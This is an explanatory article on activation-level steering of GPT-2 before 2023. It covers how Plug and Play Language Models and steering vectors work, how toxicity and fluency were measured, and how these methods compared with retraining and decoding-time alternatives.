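# Activation-level steering and detoxification of language models before 2023

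## What is activation-level steering, and what were the alternatives?

Activation-level steering controls what a language model writes by changing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The model's weights, the fixed numbers produced by training, stay the same. Most of the early work used GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019 and whose weights anyone could download. Between 2019 and 2022, several research groups used activation-level steering to push GPT-2 toward a topic, a cheerful tone or cleaner language. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues later called the practice "activation engineering" in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023). Companies that built products from language models mostly retrained their models instead, using examples and human ratings of the output.

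### One token through GPT-2

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Suppose the text so far is "The country". The smallest GPT-2 first converts "country" into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that stands for that token, and adds 768 more that encode the token's place in the text. Call the sum x. The model then passes x through 12 layers, and each layer adds to it twice:

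x ← x + attention(x)

x ← x + feed-forward(x)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running representation the residual stream. At any point it is the sum of the embedding and the output of every layer so far, so what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention moves information from one position to another. A token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To update "country", the model multiplies the query of "country" with the keys of "The" and "country", which gives one match score per token. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one, uses them to take a weighted average of the values, multiplies that average by another matrix, and adds the result to x. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel.

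The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a cache instead of recomputing them for each new word. The smallest GPT-2 stores 18,432 numbers per token, since each of its 12 layers has a key and a value of 768 numbers each. Earlier text can affect later predictions only through this cache. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) built on this fact to introduce PPLM, the method that opened this line of work.

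The feed-forward layers handle each position alone. In the smallest GPT-2 each of them has 3,072 neurons. Neuron number i compares x with a fixed vector of its own, which yields a single number mᵢ, its activity. It then adds a second fixed vector vᵢ to the running representation, scaled by that activity:

feed-forward(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₃₀₇₂v₃₀₇₂

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, call the v's value vectors. Despite the name, these vectors are unrelated to the values in attention. The 12 layers have 36,864 value vectors in total.

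After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of x with one vector for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the new token. This description leaves out layer normalization, which rescales x at several points. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) still describes language models in the same terms.

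The value vectors, the embedding table and the attention matrices are weights, which are the same for every text. The running representation x, the cached keys and values and the activities m are activations, which depend on the text. Each neuron has both a weight vector v and an activity m, so a researcher can strengthen its effect by raising m without changing v. Researchers had reason to expect steering to work because every layer already adds a vector to x, and later layers operate on whatever x contains. Adding a vector from outside is the same operation, though experiments are needed to show whether the model still produces sensible English.

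### Places to intervene

There are five main places where one can change what a model writes, each with an example from the research on GPT-2 or its successors:

- The training data. Google and DeepMind scored training text with a toxicity classifier and dropped what it flagged, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*.
- The weights. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents, which they call domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT).
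- The activations. Dathathri and colleagues shifted GPT-2's cached keys and values so that the text became more positive.
- The output probabilities. Gehman and colleagues set the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swearwords to zero.
- The choice among finished samples. Dathathri and colleagues also had GPT-2 write several passages and kept the one that a classifier rated highest.

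Decoding-time methods change the activations, the output probabilities or the choice of sample while the model is generating text, and leave its weights untouched. They require no training of the language model itself, and Gehman and colleagues cite the cost of such training as their reason for trying these methods. Turner and colleagues also list the prompt and the embeddings of its tokens as places to intervene.

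The further apart two methods intervene, the less they have in common. A word filter acts at the end, on one token at a time. It cannot stop an insult made of harmless words, and it blocks listed words even in harmless sentences. Steering changes the activations earlier in the computation, and the remaining layers can turn that change into a different subject or tone. Training acts earlier still and affects every text the model writes afterwards.

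Fine-tuning is the usual way to change the weights of a finished model. It continues the original training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. For each example, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the example more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgments instead of example texts. People compare outputs of the model, a second network learns to predict which output they prefer, and further training adjusts the language model until its outputs score well with the second network. RLHF for language models is as old as activation-level steering. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-2 in 2019, and Dathathri and colleagues used a GPT-2 that had been trained this way for positive sentiment as one of their baselines. Both methods are forms of behavioral training, because they change the weights but the people who run them look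 only at what the model writes.

### Measuring toxicity and fluency

GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of web text, some of it abusive, and could reproduce the abuse. In 2019 Eric Wallace and colleagues found strings of text that reliably triggered racist output, and Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM against those strings. Gehman and colleagues found that ordinary sentence openings could also lead to toxic text. This is a serious defect in a product such as autocomplete, so there was a commercial reason to care about toxicity. A free tool for measuring toxicity probably did as much as the commercial reason to make it the usual test. *RealToxicityPrompts* contains about 100,000 sentence openings, and Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each for most of the models they tested. That produced about 2.5 million short texts per model, far more than human raters could read.

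The tool was the Perspective API, a service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The service returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and Gehman and colleagues used 0.5 as the threshold for toxic text. Of the 241 papers in a survey by Hartmann and colleagues, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also used it to check model output and clean training data, a Jigsaw manager told Tech Brew in *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

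According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, a toxicity score of 0.8 means that eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that the score does not correspond to any such share of readers, because Jigsaw normalized the scores on a collection in which half of the comments were toxic, a far higher proportion than in any real body of text. Perspective works better for rough sorting. Three of the researchers behind *RealToxicityPrompts* judged 100 web documents themselves and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them. On 100 GPT-2 texts, agreement was 80%, and the correlation with Perspective's scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The classifier is therefore weaker on machine-written text, which steering experiments depend on.

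Perspective also systematically overrates the toxicity of sentences that merely mention a minority identity and of text in African American English, so a model can lower its score by avoiding both. PPLM's toxicity classifier was trained on comments that Jigsaw had released for a public competition. When Perspective scores PPLM's output, part of the apparent success may be agreement between two classifiers with related training labels. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without notice. Hartmann and colleagues cite a later rescoring of *RealToxicityPrompts* in which the number of openings that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Toxicity scores from different years are therefore hard to compare, but differences within one experiment, where a single version of Perspective scored every method, are more reliable. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes after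 December 31, 2026, and nobody will be able to repeat the measurements after that.

A low toxicity score is worthless if the model has stopped writing English, and strong interference with activations can have that effect. Researchers therefore report perplexity next to toxicity. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model assigns to token number i, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower values usually go with more fluent text.

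Perplexity can be used to test either the generated text or the steered model, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Dathathri and colleagues generated text with a steered GPT-2 and used a different model, the original GPT, to compute its perplexity. Turner and colleagues measured how well a steered GPT-2 could still predict sentences written by people. Perplexities from different scoring models are not comparable, and a passage that endlessly repeats one phrase can get an excellent score. Dathathri and colleagues note that the usefulness of perplexity for open-ended text is disputed. They also counted the distinct word sequences in the passages and had people rate fluency from 1 to 5.

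### Using internals without understanding them

PPLM uses gradients to steer a model without requiring anyone to know what its individual activations represent. Suppose a small classifier estimates from GPT-2's activations how positive a text is. For each activation, the gradient measures how much the estimate would rise if that activation were slightly larger. Backpropagation computes all these values in one backward pass through the network, and PPLM can then move thousands of activations at once in the direction that raises the estimate.

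Geva and colleagues started instead with individual components of the model. They multiplied each value vector by the vocabulary's embedding matrix, as the model does with x in its final step, and looked at which words scored highest. For some vectors, these were words such as "safe" and "thank". They picked ten promising vectors by hand in less than five minutes and increased the activations of the corresponding neurons. The method depends on a claim about what particular components do, so it should fail if that claim is wrong.

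The distinction is not perfectly sharp. In a second version, Geva and colleagues used Perspective instead of a person to grade the words, and other researchers have chosen neurons purely by statistics. Still, the distinction affects what a result can prove. If a gradient method works, it shows that the activations influence the attribute, but it doesn't explain how. If it works poorly, that is only weak evidence against interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a network. Interpretability research had not got far with transformers at the time. In December 2021, two years after PPLM, Elhage and colleagues set out to reverse-engineer transformers, but they restricted themselves to models with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. They named their lack of progress on feed-forward layers as a major weakness of the work.

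### Two precursors

PPLM owes its name and its basic recipe to image generation. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, combined a network that draws images from a hidden code h with a separate classifier that recognizes what an image shows. To obtain a picture of category y, they changed the code step by step:

h ← h + ε₁ ∇log p(h) + ε₂ ∇log p(y | h) + noise

The second gradient moves the code toward images that the classifier assigns to y. The first moves it back toward codes that yield realistic images of any kind, and the noise adds variety. Both gradients are necessary, because following the classifier alone can lead to images that it labels with great confidence but that no person can recognize. Similarly, following a sentiment classifier alone can produce gibberish that it classifies as having the desired sentiment.

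The method was "plug and play" because researchers could swap the classifier without retraining the generator. In an earlier version, a generator trained on one collection of photographs produced images of ballrooms and jail cells when the researchers attached a scene classifier. Nguyen and colleagues expected the approach to work on other kinds of data. One of them, Jason Yosinski, was later a senior author of the PPLM paper.

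The other precursor dealt with text from the start but had a different aim. In *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019) asked whether an already trained language model could serve as a general-purpose decoder, a component that turns any suitable vector into the sentence it represents. Their model was an LSTM, an older design that carries a hidden state from each word to the next. They froze its weights, added the same vector z to the hidden state at every step, and used an optimizer to search for the z that made a given sentence most probable. Then they checked whether the model generated that sentence when run with that z.

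For their largest model, with a z of 4,096 numbers, at least 99% of the tokens matched on 100 news sentences from outside the training data. A model half that size reached at least 84%, and longer sentences were harder to recover. The search depended heavily on the choice of optimizer and starting point. The result showed that a vector added to a frozen model can in principle determine its output word for word. It did not provide a way to make text more polite or less toxic, because each vector encoded one known sentence and required its own search. Dathathri and colleagues, who followed Nguyen's method closely, mention this work in a single sentence as "interesting but tangential". Nishant Subramani returned to the idea in 2022, using a transformer, and called the results steering vectors.

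## How did Plug and Play Language Models steer GPT-2 with a classifier?

Dathathri and colleagues, most of them at Uber's AI lab, released Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) in December 2019. They used it to steer the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which has 24 layers and represents each token with 1,024 numbers. For each token, PPLM shifts the cached keys and values to raise the classifier's estimate that the text has the desired attribute, and GPT-2 then predicts the token again from the shifted cache.

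### Bayes' rule and the sampling problem

Write x for a text and a for an attribute such as positive sentiment. GPT-2 provides p(x), the probability of the text, and a classifier provides p(a|x), the probability that the text has the attribute. Bayes' rule combines them:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) p(a | x)

The left side is the distribution of texts that have the attribute. Modeling it directly would require training a model for each attribute, whereas the right side needs only GPT-2 and a classifier. In *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models*, Madotto, Molino and Liu (2019) point out that recognizing positive text is easier than writing it, so the classifier can be tiny. Their sentiment classifier has about 5,000 parameters.

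The formula can score a finished text but does not generate one. The simplest way to generate one is to have GPT-2 write texts until the classifier accepts one. If one text in 1,000 is about the desired topic, this takes 1,000 texts on average, and a combination of two unrelated topics that are each this rare takes about a million. PPLM instead adapts the gradient steps that Nguyen and colleagues had used for images. In *run pplm*, Uber AI's script for the method, these steps contain no noise, and all the randomness comes from drawing the tokens. The resulting passages are more likely to have the desired attribute, but they follow p(x|a) only approximately.

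### From one token to the next

Let Hₜ stand for the cached keys and values of all tokens before the newest one, xₜ. An ordinary step of GPT-2 is

oₜ₊₁, Hₜ₊₁ = LM(xₜ, Hₜ)

where oₜ₊₁ is the activation of the last layer, from which the softmax computes the probabilities pₜ₊₁ of the next token. PPLM replaces Hₜ with Hₜ + ΔHₜ. The shift ΔHₜ has as many entries as the cache, which is 49,152 per token in this model, and it starts at zero. PPLM then goes through these steps:

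1. GPT-2 processes xₜ with the shifted cache, and the attribute model computes log p(a | Hₜ + ΔHₜ) from the result.
2. Backpropagation yields the gradient g of that value with respect to ΔHₜ.
3. PPLM moves the shift along the gradient: ΔHₜ ← ΔHₜ + α g / ‖g‖^γ
4. PPLM repeats steps 1 to 3. Dathathri and colleagues used three rounds for topics and ten for sentiment and toxicity.
5. GPT-2 processes xₜ once more with the final shift. PPLM mixes the resulting probabilities with those of the unmodified GPT-2 and draws the next token from the ten most probable candidates.

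In step 3, α is the step size and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, which PPLM computes separately for each layer. Dividing by ‖g‖^γ keeps layers with large gradients from receiving most of the change. For sentiment, γ is 1, so each update moves each layer's cache by exactly α = 0.03, and ten updates move it by at most 0.3, regardless of the gradient's length.

For topics, γ is 1.5 and PPLM divides by the largest gradient so far in the passage. A passage about space should mention planets only occasionally, and according to Dathathri and colleagues, dividing by the largest gradient makes the updates smaller where a topical word is unlikely to appear.

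PPLM starts each new token from the cache it has already shifted, so the changes accumulate as the passage grows. Dathathri and colleagues describe them as gradual reinterpretations of the past. The earlier words stay the same, but GPT-2 continues as if they had meant something slightly different. When steering toward a topic, PPLM changes only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens, which made the passages more fluent and saved computation. When steering with a trained classifier, it changes the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

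The step size, α, sets the strength of the steering, and a value of zero leaves GPT-2 unchanged. Dathathri and colleagues show its effect with the prompt "The potato" and the topic of science. Without steering, GPT-2 generated text about potato chips as a snack. At α = 0.001, the text described the potato as a food and medicinal plant, and at 0.01 it cited researchers from Johns Hopkins on the potato's health risks. At 0.1, the text broke down after a few words and repeated "experiment" to the end.

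### A word list or a trained layer

The simplest attribute model is a bag of words, a list of words that belong to a topic. The one for space has 18 entries, among them "planet", "orbit" and "astronaut". It needs no training, since the estimate comes straight from GPT-2's own predictions:

log p(a | x) = log( pₜ₊₁(w₁) + pₜ₊₁(w₂) + … + pₜ₊₁(wₖ) )

The sum of the listed words' probabilities is the probability that the next token is on the list. Its gradient raises each listed word's score in proportion to the word's current probability, so words that fit the sentence get most of the increase. Words outside the list also become more likely if they are related to it. In one passage steered toward science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first word from the list. This effect on related words is the main advantage over raising the listed words' probabilities directly,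 which doesn't make related words more likely.

Sentiment is harder to express as a list of words, because ordinary words can combine into praise or complaint. For such attributes, Dathathri and colleagues trained a discriminator, a single-layer classifier. It averages GPT-2's final-layer activations over all tokens of the text, then multiplies the average by a vector of 1,024 weights for each class and adds a constant. They trained the sentiment discriminator on sentences from movie reviews, sorted into five grades from very negative to very positive. Its gradients could also steer text on other subjects, such as passages that began with "The lake" or "The pizza".

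PPLM's classifier works from an average over the text, which does not record the position of each word. For this reason, Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), who tested several methods on restaurant reviews in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, left PPLM out of four of their five classifier-guided tasks. Those four prescribed the grammar or length of the sentence. In the fifth, the review had to contain a given fact, for example that the food is Japanese. PPLM succeeded in 9.9% of cases, compared with 69.9% for FUDGE, a method that adjusts output probabilities and leaves activations unchanged. Li and colleagues suspect that PPLM is better suited to controlling broad qualities of a text than specific content.

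### Why PPLM looks only one token ahead

Steering with a word list requires only the probabilities of the next token, but a discriminator has to process the token itself, which GPT-2 has not yet chosen. Sampling a token would break the chain of derivatives, because a choice between separate words has no gradient. PPLM therefore feeds GPT-2 a blend of all possible next tokens. *run pplm* computes it as the average of their embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, and *FAST* (2022), which applies PPLM to a different language model, calls it a "soft" token. If "good" has a probability of 0.6 and "bad" 0.4, the blend is 0.6 times the embedding of "good" plus 0.4 times that of "bad". A small change in the cache alters the weights, the blend and the discriminator's estimate, so backpropagation can trace the effect back to the cache.

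The estimate is biased because the blend doesn't correspond to any real word. Dathathri and colleagues considered two established techniques that use sampled tokens instead, but expected them to converge more slowly. Looking two tokens ahead would require another pass through GPT-2 to predict a second blend from the first, and would probably increase the error. They settled for a greedy objective, in which PPLM improves the estimate for the text so far plus one token, even though the attribute belongs to the whole passage.

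PPLM is greedy. It favors a token only for its immediate effect on the classifier's estimate, so it cannot choose words that prepare for later ones. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains its classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute. Given the topic of space, it wrote about "a mysterious ship" that would land on Earth. "Ship" was not on the word list, but it led to "Earth", which was. PPLM also writes from left to right and cannot go back to repair a bad choice, as Li and colleagues note.

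Yang and Klein also tested both methods on completing rhymed couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. FUDGE produced a line with correct rhyme, metre and sentence ending in 44% of cases, and PPLM in none. PPLM probably failed because its classifiers for rhyme and metre were very poor, rather than because it steers greedily. It can only steer toward what its classifier can detect in the activations, and Yang and Klein suspect that GPT-2's last layer does not hold information about rhyme and metre in a form that a shallow classifier can extract.

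### Keeping the text readable

Following a sentiment classifier alone produces gibberish, such as "great great great great great", an example given by Madotto and colleagues. PPLM has two safeguards that keep its output close to the original GPT-2's.

One is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write p for the next-token probabilities of the unmodified GPT-2 and p̃ for those of the steered one. The quantity that PPLM increases is then

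log p(a | Hₜ + ΔHₜ) − λ Σ p̃(w) log( p̃(w) / p(w) )

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and λ is 0.01. The penalty acts on the shift itself. Between two shifts that please the classifier equally, PPLM prefers the one that disturbs GPT-2's other predictions less.

The other safeguard, geometric-mean fusion, acts when PPLM draws the token:

p_final(w) ∝ p̃(w)^0.9 · p(w)^0.1

The exponent varied between 0.8 and 0.95 depending on the attribute. Suppose the exponent is 0.9 and steering has raised a word's probability to 0.1. Fusion cuts this to 0.05 before rescaling if the unmodified GPT-2 gives the word a probability of 0.0001, and to 0.02 if it gives the word one in 100 million. Fusion therefore barely changes the probabilities of sensible words and lowers those of words that make no sense in the context. The script computes the unmodified probability, p, by running GPT-2 over the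 actual text with a fresh cache, so the accumulated shifts do not affect it.

Neither safeguard does much to prevent repetition. Once a passage contains "experiment experiment experiment", the unmodified GPT-2 probably also rates a fourth "experiment" as likely, so both safeguards favor it. To limit repetition, Dathathri and colleagues could stop the updates after the first 20 tokens, which kept one passage from ending in a string of "experiment". They also discarded finished passages with too few distinct words and word sequences. In experiments with another model, *FAST* also reports that PPLM's output "tends to be repetitive" and adds a penalty on repeated words.

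The last component, ranking, is optional. PPLM generates ten passages, drops the repetitive ones and keeps those that the attribute model scores highest. This second use of the classifier evaluates complete passages, which partly makes up for how little the gradient steps account for later text. Ranking works equally well without steering, so the experiments have to measure the effects of the two separately.

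All these settings need tuning for each model. In the notes to their published code, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues warn that the models in the main folder differ from those in the paper and need settings that differ from the paper's by a factor of about five. A researcher who runs PPLM as a baseline with the paper's settings may therefore be testing a poorly tuned version.

### What steering added to ranking

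To separate the effects of steering and ranking in PPLM, Dathathri and colleagues compared four variants: plain GPT-2, GPT-2 with ranking, GPT-2 with steering, and GPT-2 with both. For topics, they generated 420 passages per variant, three for each combination of seven topics and 20 neutral openings such as "In summary". For sentiment, they generated 90 per variant, half meant to be very positive and half very negative. Nine paid annotators judged the passages in pairs, three annotators to a pair, without knowing which variant had produced them. They marked whether the first, the second, both or neither had the intended topic or sentiment, and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

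| Variant | On topic | Fluency (topics) | Correct sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steering only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steering and ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

In topic control, steering accounted for nearly all of the improvement. It quadrupled the share of passages on topic while making them slightly less fluent. Ranking added about five percentage points, with or without steering. Ranking added so little partly because only about one in ten unsteered passages was on topic. The researchers kept three of every ten, so even a perfect ranking would have left most of the kept passages off topic.

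Success also varied widely by topic. With steering and ranking, 69% of the passages about politics were on topic, but only 27% of those about the military were. For steering alone, the paper reports 4.7% for space and 5.8% for computers, but with these values the seven topics average 34%, not the reported 46.9%. A later replication by Yang and Klein suggests that the reported average is right. They ran PPLM without ranking on the same seven topics, and their own annotators found 45% of the passages on topic.

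Steering did less well on sentiment. Averaged across positive and negative sentiment, steering alone did no better than ranking, and it lowered fluency by three quarters of a point, while ranking raised it slightly. Steering alone increased the share of positive passages from 3.7% to 41.5%, but the share of negative ones only from 34.8% to 37.8%, well within the noise for 45 passages. It also failed to increase a third attribute, clickbait, which plain GPT-2 produced 36.3% of the time and steering alone produced 33.3% of the time. Steering seems to have helped most where GPT-2 rarely produced the attribute by itself.

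Steering and ranking together did much better than either alone, on both sentiment and clickbait. A plausible explanation is that steering produced more strongly positive or negative passages but also more garbled ones, and that ranking discarded the garbled ones. If so, PPLM's best results depended on generating ten passages for each one it kept.

On the sentiment task, steering alone barely changed perplexity (41.8, against 42.1 for plain GPT-2), although the annotators found the passages clearly worse. Repetition may explain this, since it lowers perplexity.

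PPLM could also raise its own classifier's score without producing the intended attribute. Dathathri and colleagues therefore evaluated the passages with a second classifier, trained on a different set of movie reviews. It classified 52.2% of the passages from plain GPT-2 as having the intended sentiment, compared with 78.8% of those produced with steering and ranking. The order of the variants was almost the same as with human judges, but the gaps were smaller. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up on a chatbot, reported a larger discrepancy. The classifiers that had guided PPLM classified 73% of its replies as having the intended attribute, while independent classifiers did so for 50%. Some of the apparent success was an artifact of the guiding classifier, which is a good reason to rely on the human ratings.

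### CTRL and weighted decoding

CTRL, a language model from Salesforce, was an alternative that needed more compute. Keskar and colleagues trained it from scratch with about 50 control codes, which are labels such as "Politics" placed at the start of a text to determine what follows. It has 1.6 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the GPT-2 that PPLM steered. Five of the seven topics had a matching code. In a direct comparison, annotators judged 56.0% of PPLM's passages and 50.0% of CTRL's to be on topic, with equal fluency. On sentiment, CTRL led 76.7% to 70.0%. Neither difference means much, because the comparison used only 100 CTRL texts for topics and 30 for sentiment.

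PPLM trains a few thousand parameters at most, so matching CTRL, a much larger, purpose-built model, was still a good result. The comparison somewhat favored PPLM, which used ranking to pick the best of ten passages or of three, while CTRL wrote a single text for each opening. PPLM also scored higher than the GPT-2 that OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

Weighted decoding, an alternative that takes less computation, changes the output probabilities directly and leaves the activations alone. For topics, Dathathri and colleagues multiplied the probability of every listed word by 11 and sampled from the five most likely tokens. Annotators judged 35.7% of these passages to be on topic, compared with 47.8% for PPLM with ranking. For sentiment, the researchers weighted each candidate token by the discriminator's estimate, but only 18.9% of the passages had the right sentiment, about the same as for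 plain GPT-2.

The percentages depend on what the annotators saw next to a passage. On the same sentiment task, PPLM with ranking scored 73.7% when shown with its own variants and 61.1% when shown with weighted decoding, so comparing methods within one test is safer than comparing them across tests.

Yang and Klein repeated the topic comparison without ranking, and weighted decoding stayed on topic slightly more often than PPLM (49% against 45%). But its fluency score was only 2.50, against 4.05 for PPLM, because it often just repeated the listed words. They also counted the different words in each passage that were closely related to the list but not on it. The average was 0.22 with plain GPT-2, 0.48 with PPLM and 0.14 with weighted decoding. This is the best evidence for the claim that changing activations moves a passage toward a subject, whereas changing output probabilities mostly inserts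 vocabulary. But FUDGE, which also changes output probabilities, reached 0.59 using a classifier that makes predictions about the rest of the text, so the advantage is not exclusive to activation methods.

### The detoxification test

To reduce toxicity, PPLM uses a discriminator for toxic text and moves against its gradient. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can make GPT-2 more abusive by flipping the sign back. They ran the test with ten updates per token and no ranking, so the whole effect comes from steering and the two methods that keep the output close to the original GPT-2's.

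Plug and Play Language Models tested detoxification with two kinds of prompts. Ten were adversarial triggers, near-nonsensical strings generated with Wallace and colleagues' code. The other three were the single words "Asians", "Jews" and "Blacks". For each prompt, GPT-2 generated 50 passages with steering and 50 without, and four volunteers labeled them as toxic or not. Using human judges avoids the problem that the discriminator and the Perspective API were trained on related data.

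| Prompt | Toxic without steering | Toxic with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ten adversarial triggers | 318 of 500 (63.6%) | 23 of 500 (4.6%) |
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 (12%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 (8%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

Toxicity fell for every trigger, from between 48% and 82% to between 2% and 12%, which is far too large an effect to be chance. It is unclear how far the result generalizes. The triggers came from one procedure, and eight of the ten contain the same outdated racial term, so they are more like variants of a single attack. They were also tailored to the unmodified GPT-2, and such strings may stop working when almost anything inside the network changes. Dathathri and colleagues did not try random shifts of the same size for comparison, nor did they search for new triggers against the steered model, as a determined attacker would.

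The ordinary prompts are closer to what a product would encounter, but their samples are too small to show whether steering reduces toxicity. The rise from 8% to 10% for "Blacks" is a difference of one passage. Across the three prompts, 15 of 150 passages were toxic without steering and 10 of 150 were toxic with it. A standard 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from a drop of about ten percentage points to a rise of about three, so steering could remove nearly all toxicity or make it slightly worse. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would have required about 430 passages per condition.

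A low count of toxic passages is also weak evidence of detoxification unless the passages are readable. Dathathri and colleagues give no fluency ratings for this test, and they published no samples because they thought the offense would outweigh the scientific benefit. The settings were close to those of the sentiment experiment without ranking, in which fluency had dropped to 2.79, so the volunteers may have judged some passages harmless because they were garbled. Finding out how well PPLM detoxifies text required a much larger set of ordinary prompts and a measure of fluency, and Gehman and colleagues ran that test in 2020.

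## Can one vector added to a frozen model control what it writes?

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) extended the 2019 search for sentence vectors from an LSTM to the smallest GPT-2. They used one fixed vector of 768 numbers per sentence and no classifier. For nearly every English sentence they tried, they found a vector that made the model write it exactly. They concluded that these steering vectors can control frozen language models effectively, but most of their experiments tested whether GPT-2 could reproduce sentences they already had, which is a much narrower ability than control over new text.

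### Finding the vector for a sentence

Suppose the target sentence consists of the tokens x₁ to x_T. Its steering vector is the z that makes GPT-2 most likely to write those tokens in that order:

ẑ = argmax_z Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

where p is GPT-2's probability for the next token with z added to its activations. No formula gives this vector directly, so Subramani and colleagues searched for it by gradient descent:

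1. Fill z with random numbers.
2. Run GPT-2 on the target sentence with z added, and compute the probability of each token given the correct tokens before it.
3. Use backpropagation to compute how each of the 768 numbers in z affects the sum above.
4. Change z slightly in the direction that raises the sum and return to step 2, for at most 500 rounds.

Unlike PPLM's updates, this search is over before the model writes anything.

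To test a vector, the researchers gave GPT-2 only z and the marker that opens a text, and took the most probable token at every step. This is stricter than the search, in which GPT-2 always receives the correct preceding tokens, because a model that gets an early token wrong in the test has to continue from its own mistake. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) measured how much this matters for vectors placed in front of the text in newer models. With these vectors, Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, got 99% of the tokens right when it was given the correct preceding tokens but only 0.2% when it wrote by itself, because the errors fell on the first two tokens. The GPT-2 results don't have this weakness, since they come from text the model wrote by itself.

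The test set contained 256 sentences of 5 to 128 words, taken equally from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. Subramani and colleagues scored the output with BLEU-4, which measures how many sequences of one to four words two texts share. A score of 100 means the output matched the target.

### Where the vector has to enter

The result depended heavily on the place where the vector entered the network. Subramani and colleagues number GPT-2's 12 layers from 0 to 11.

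| Where the vector enters | BLEU, added at every position | BLEU, added at the first position only |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 33.99 | – |
| Layer 0, after attention | 33.25 | – |
| Layer 0, after feed-forward | 97.68 | – |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after feed-forward | 100.0 | 99.25 |
| All layers | 100.0 | 91.72 |
| Layer 11, after attention | 86.04 | – |
| Layer 11, after feed-forward | 6.29 | – |
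| Output head | 6.72 | – |

A vector added in the middle of the network can determine a whole sentence, even if it is added only at the first position. It changes the keys and values that the remaining layers compute and cache for that position, and these affect later tokens through attention.

The failure at the output head, the final step that turns activations into word scores, follows from the arithmetic. If e_w is the vector for word w, the score of w becomes

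(x + z) · e_w = x · e_w + z · e_w

The second term is the same at every position, so a vector added here can make "turkey" more likely throughout the sentence but cannot make "turkey" the fifth word and "sandwich" the sixth. Weighted decoding has the same limitation, and in the comparisons with PPLM it had mostly inserted listed words. Subramani and colleagues suggest that methods acting on the output probabilities might improve if they changed activations lower in the model instead.

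They attribute the poor result at the embedding to the simple, low-level information that embeddings contain. The search probably also contributed. In *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Subramani and Suresh ran a similar experiment on GPT-2 with four random starting points per sentence. At the embedding, the average score was 44.6, but the best of the four starts averaged 71.9, so most searches evidently missed good vectors that existed.

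Subramani and colleagues also tried placing the vector in front of the text, like an extra prompt token, instead of adding it to existing activations. One such vector reached a BLEU of 81.7, five reached 94.3 and ten reached 98.7. Using 50 brought no further gain and still did slightly worse than one vector in a middle layer. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) later got more out of a single input vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, they found vectors that let Pythia-160M, a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, predict 80-token passages with at least 99% accuracy, but their test was easier because they supplied the correct preceding tokens.

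### Does the vector simply store the sentence?

Subramani and colleagues hypothesized that the model already contains the information needed to produce a sentence, and that it only has to be extracted. Another possibility is that the search encodes the sentence in the vector and GPT-2 only decodes it. The vector has enough capacity for this, since 768 numbers at 16 bits each hold 12,288 bits, while even a random sequence of 128 GPT-2 tokens takes only about 2,000 bits.

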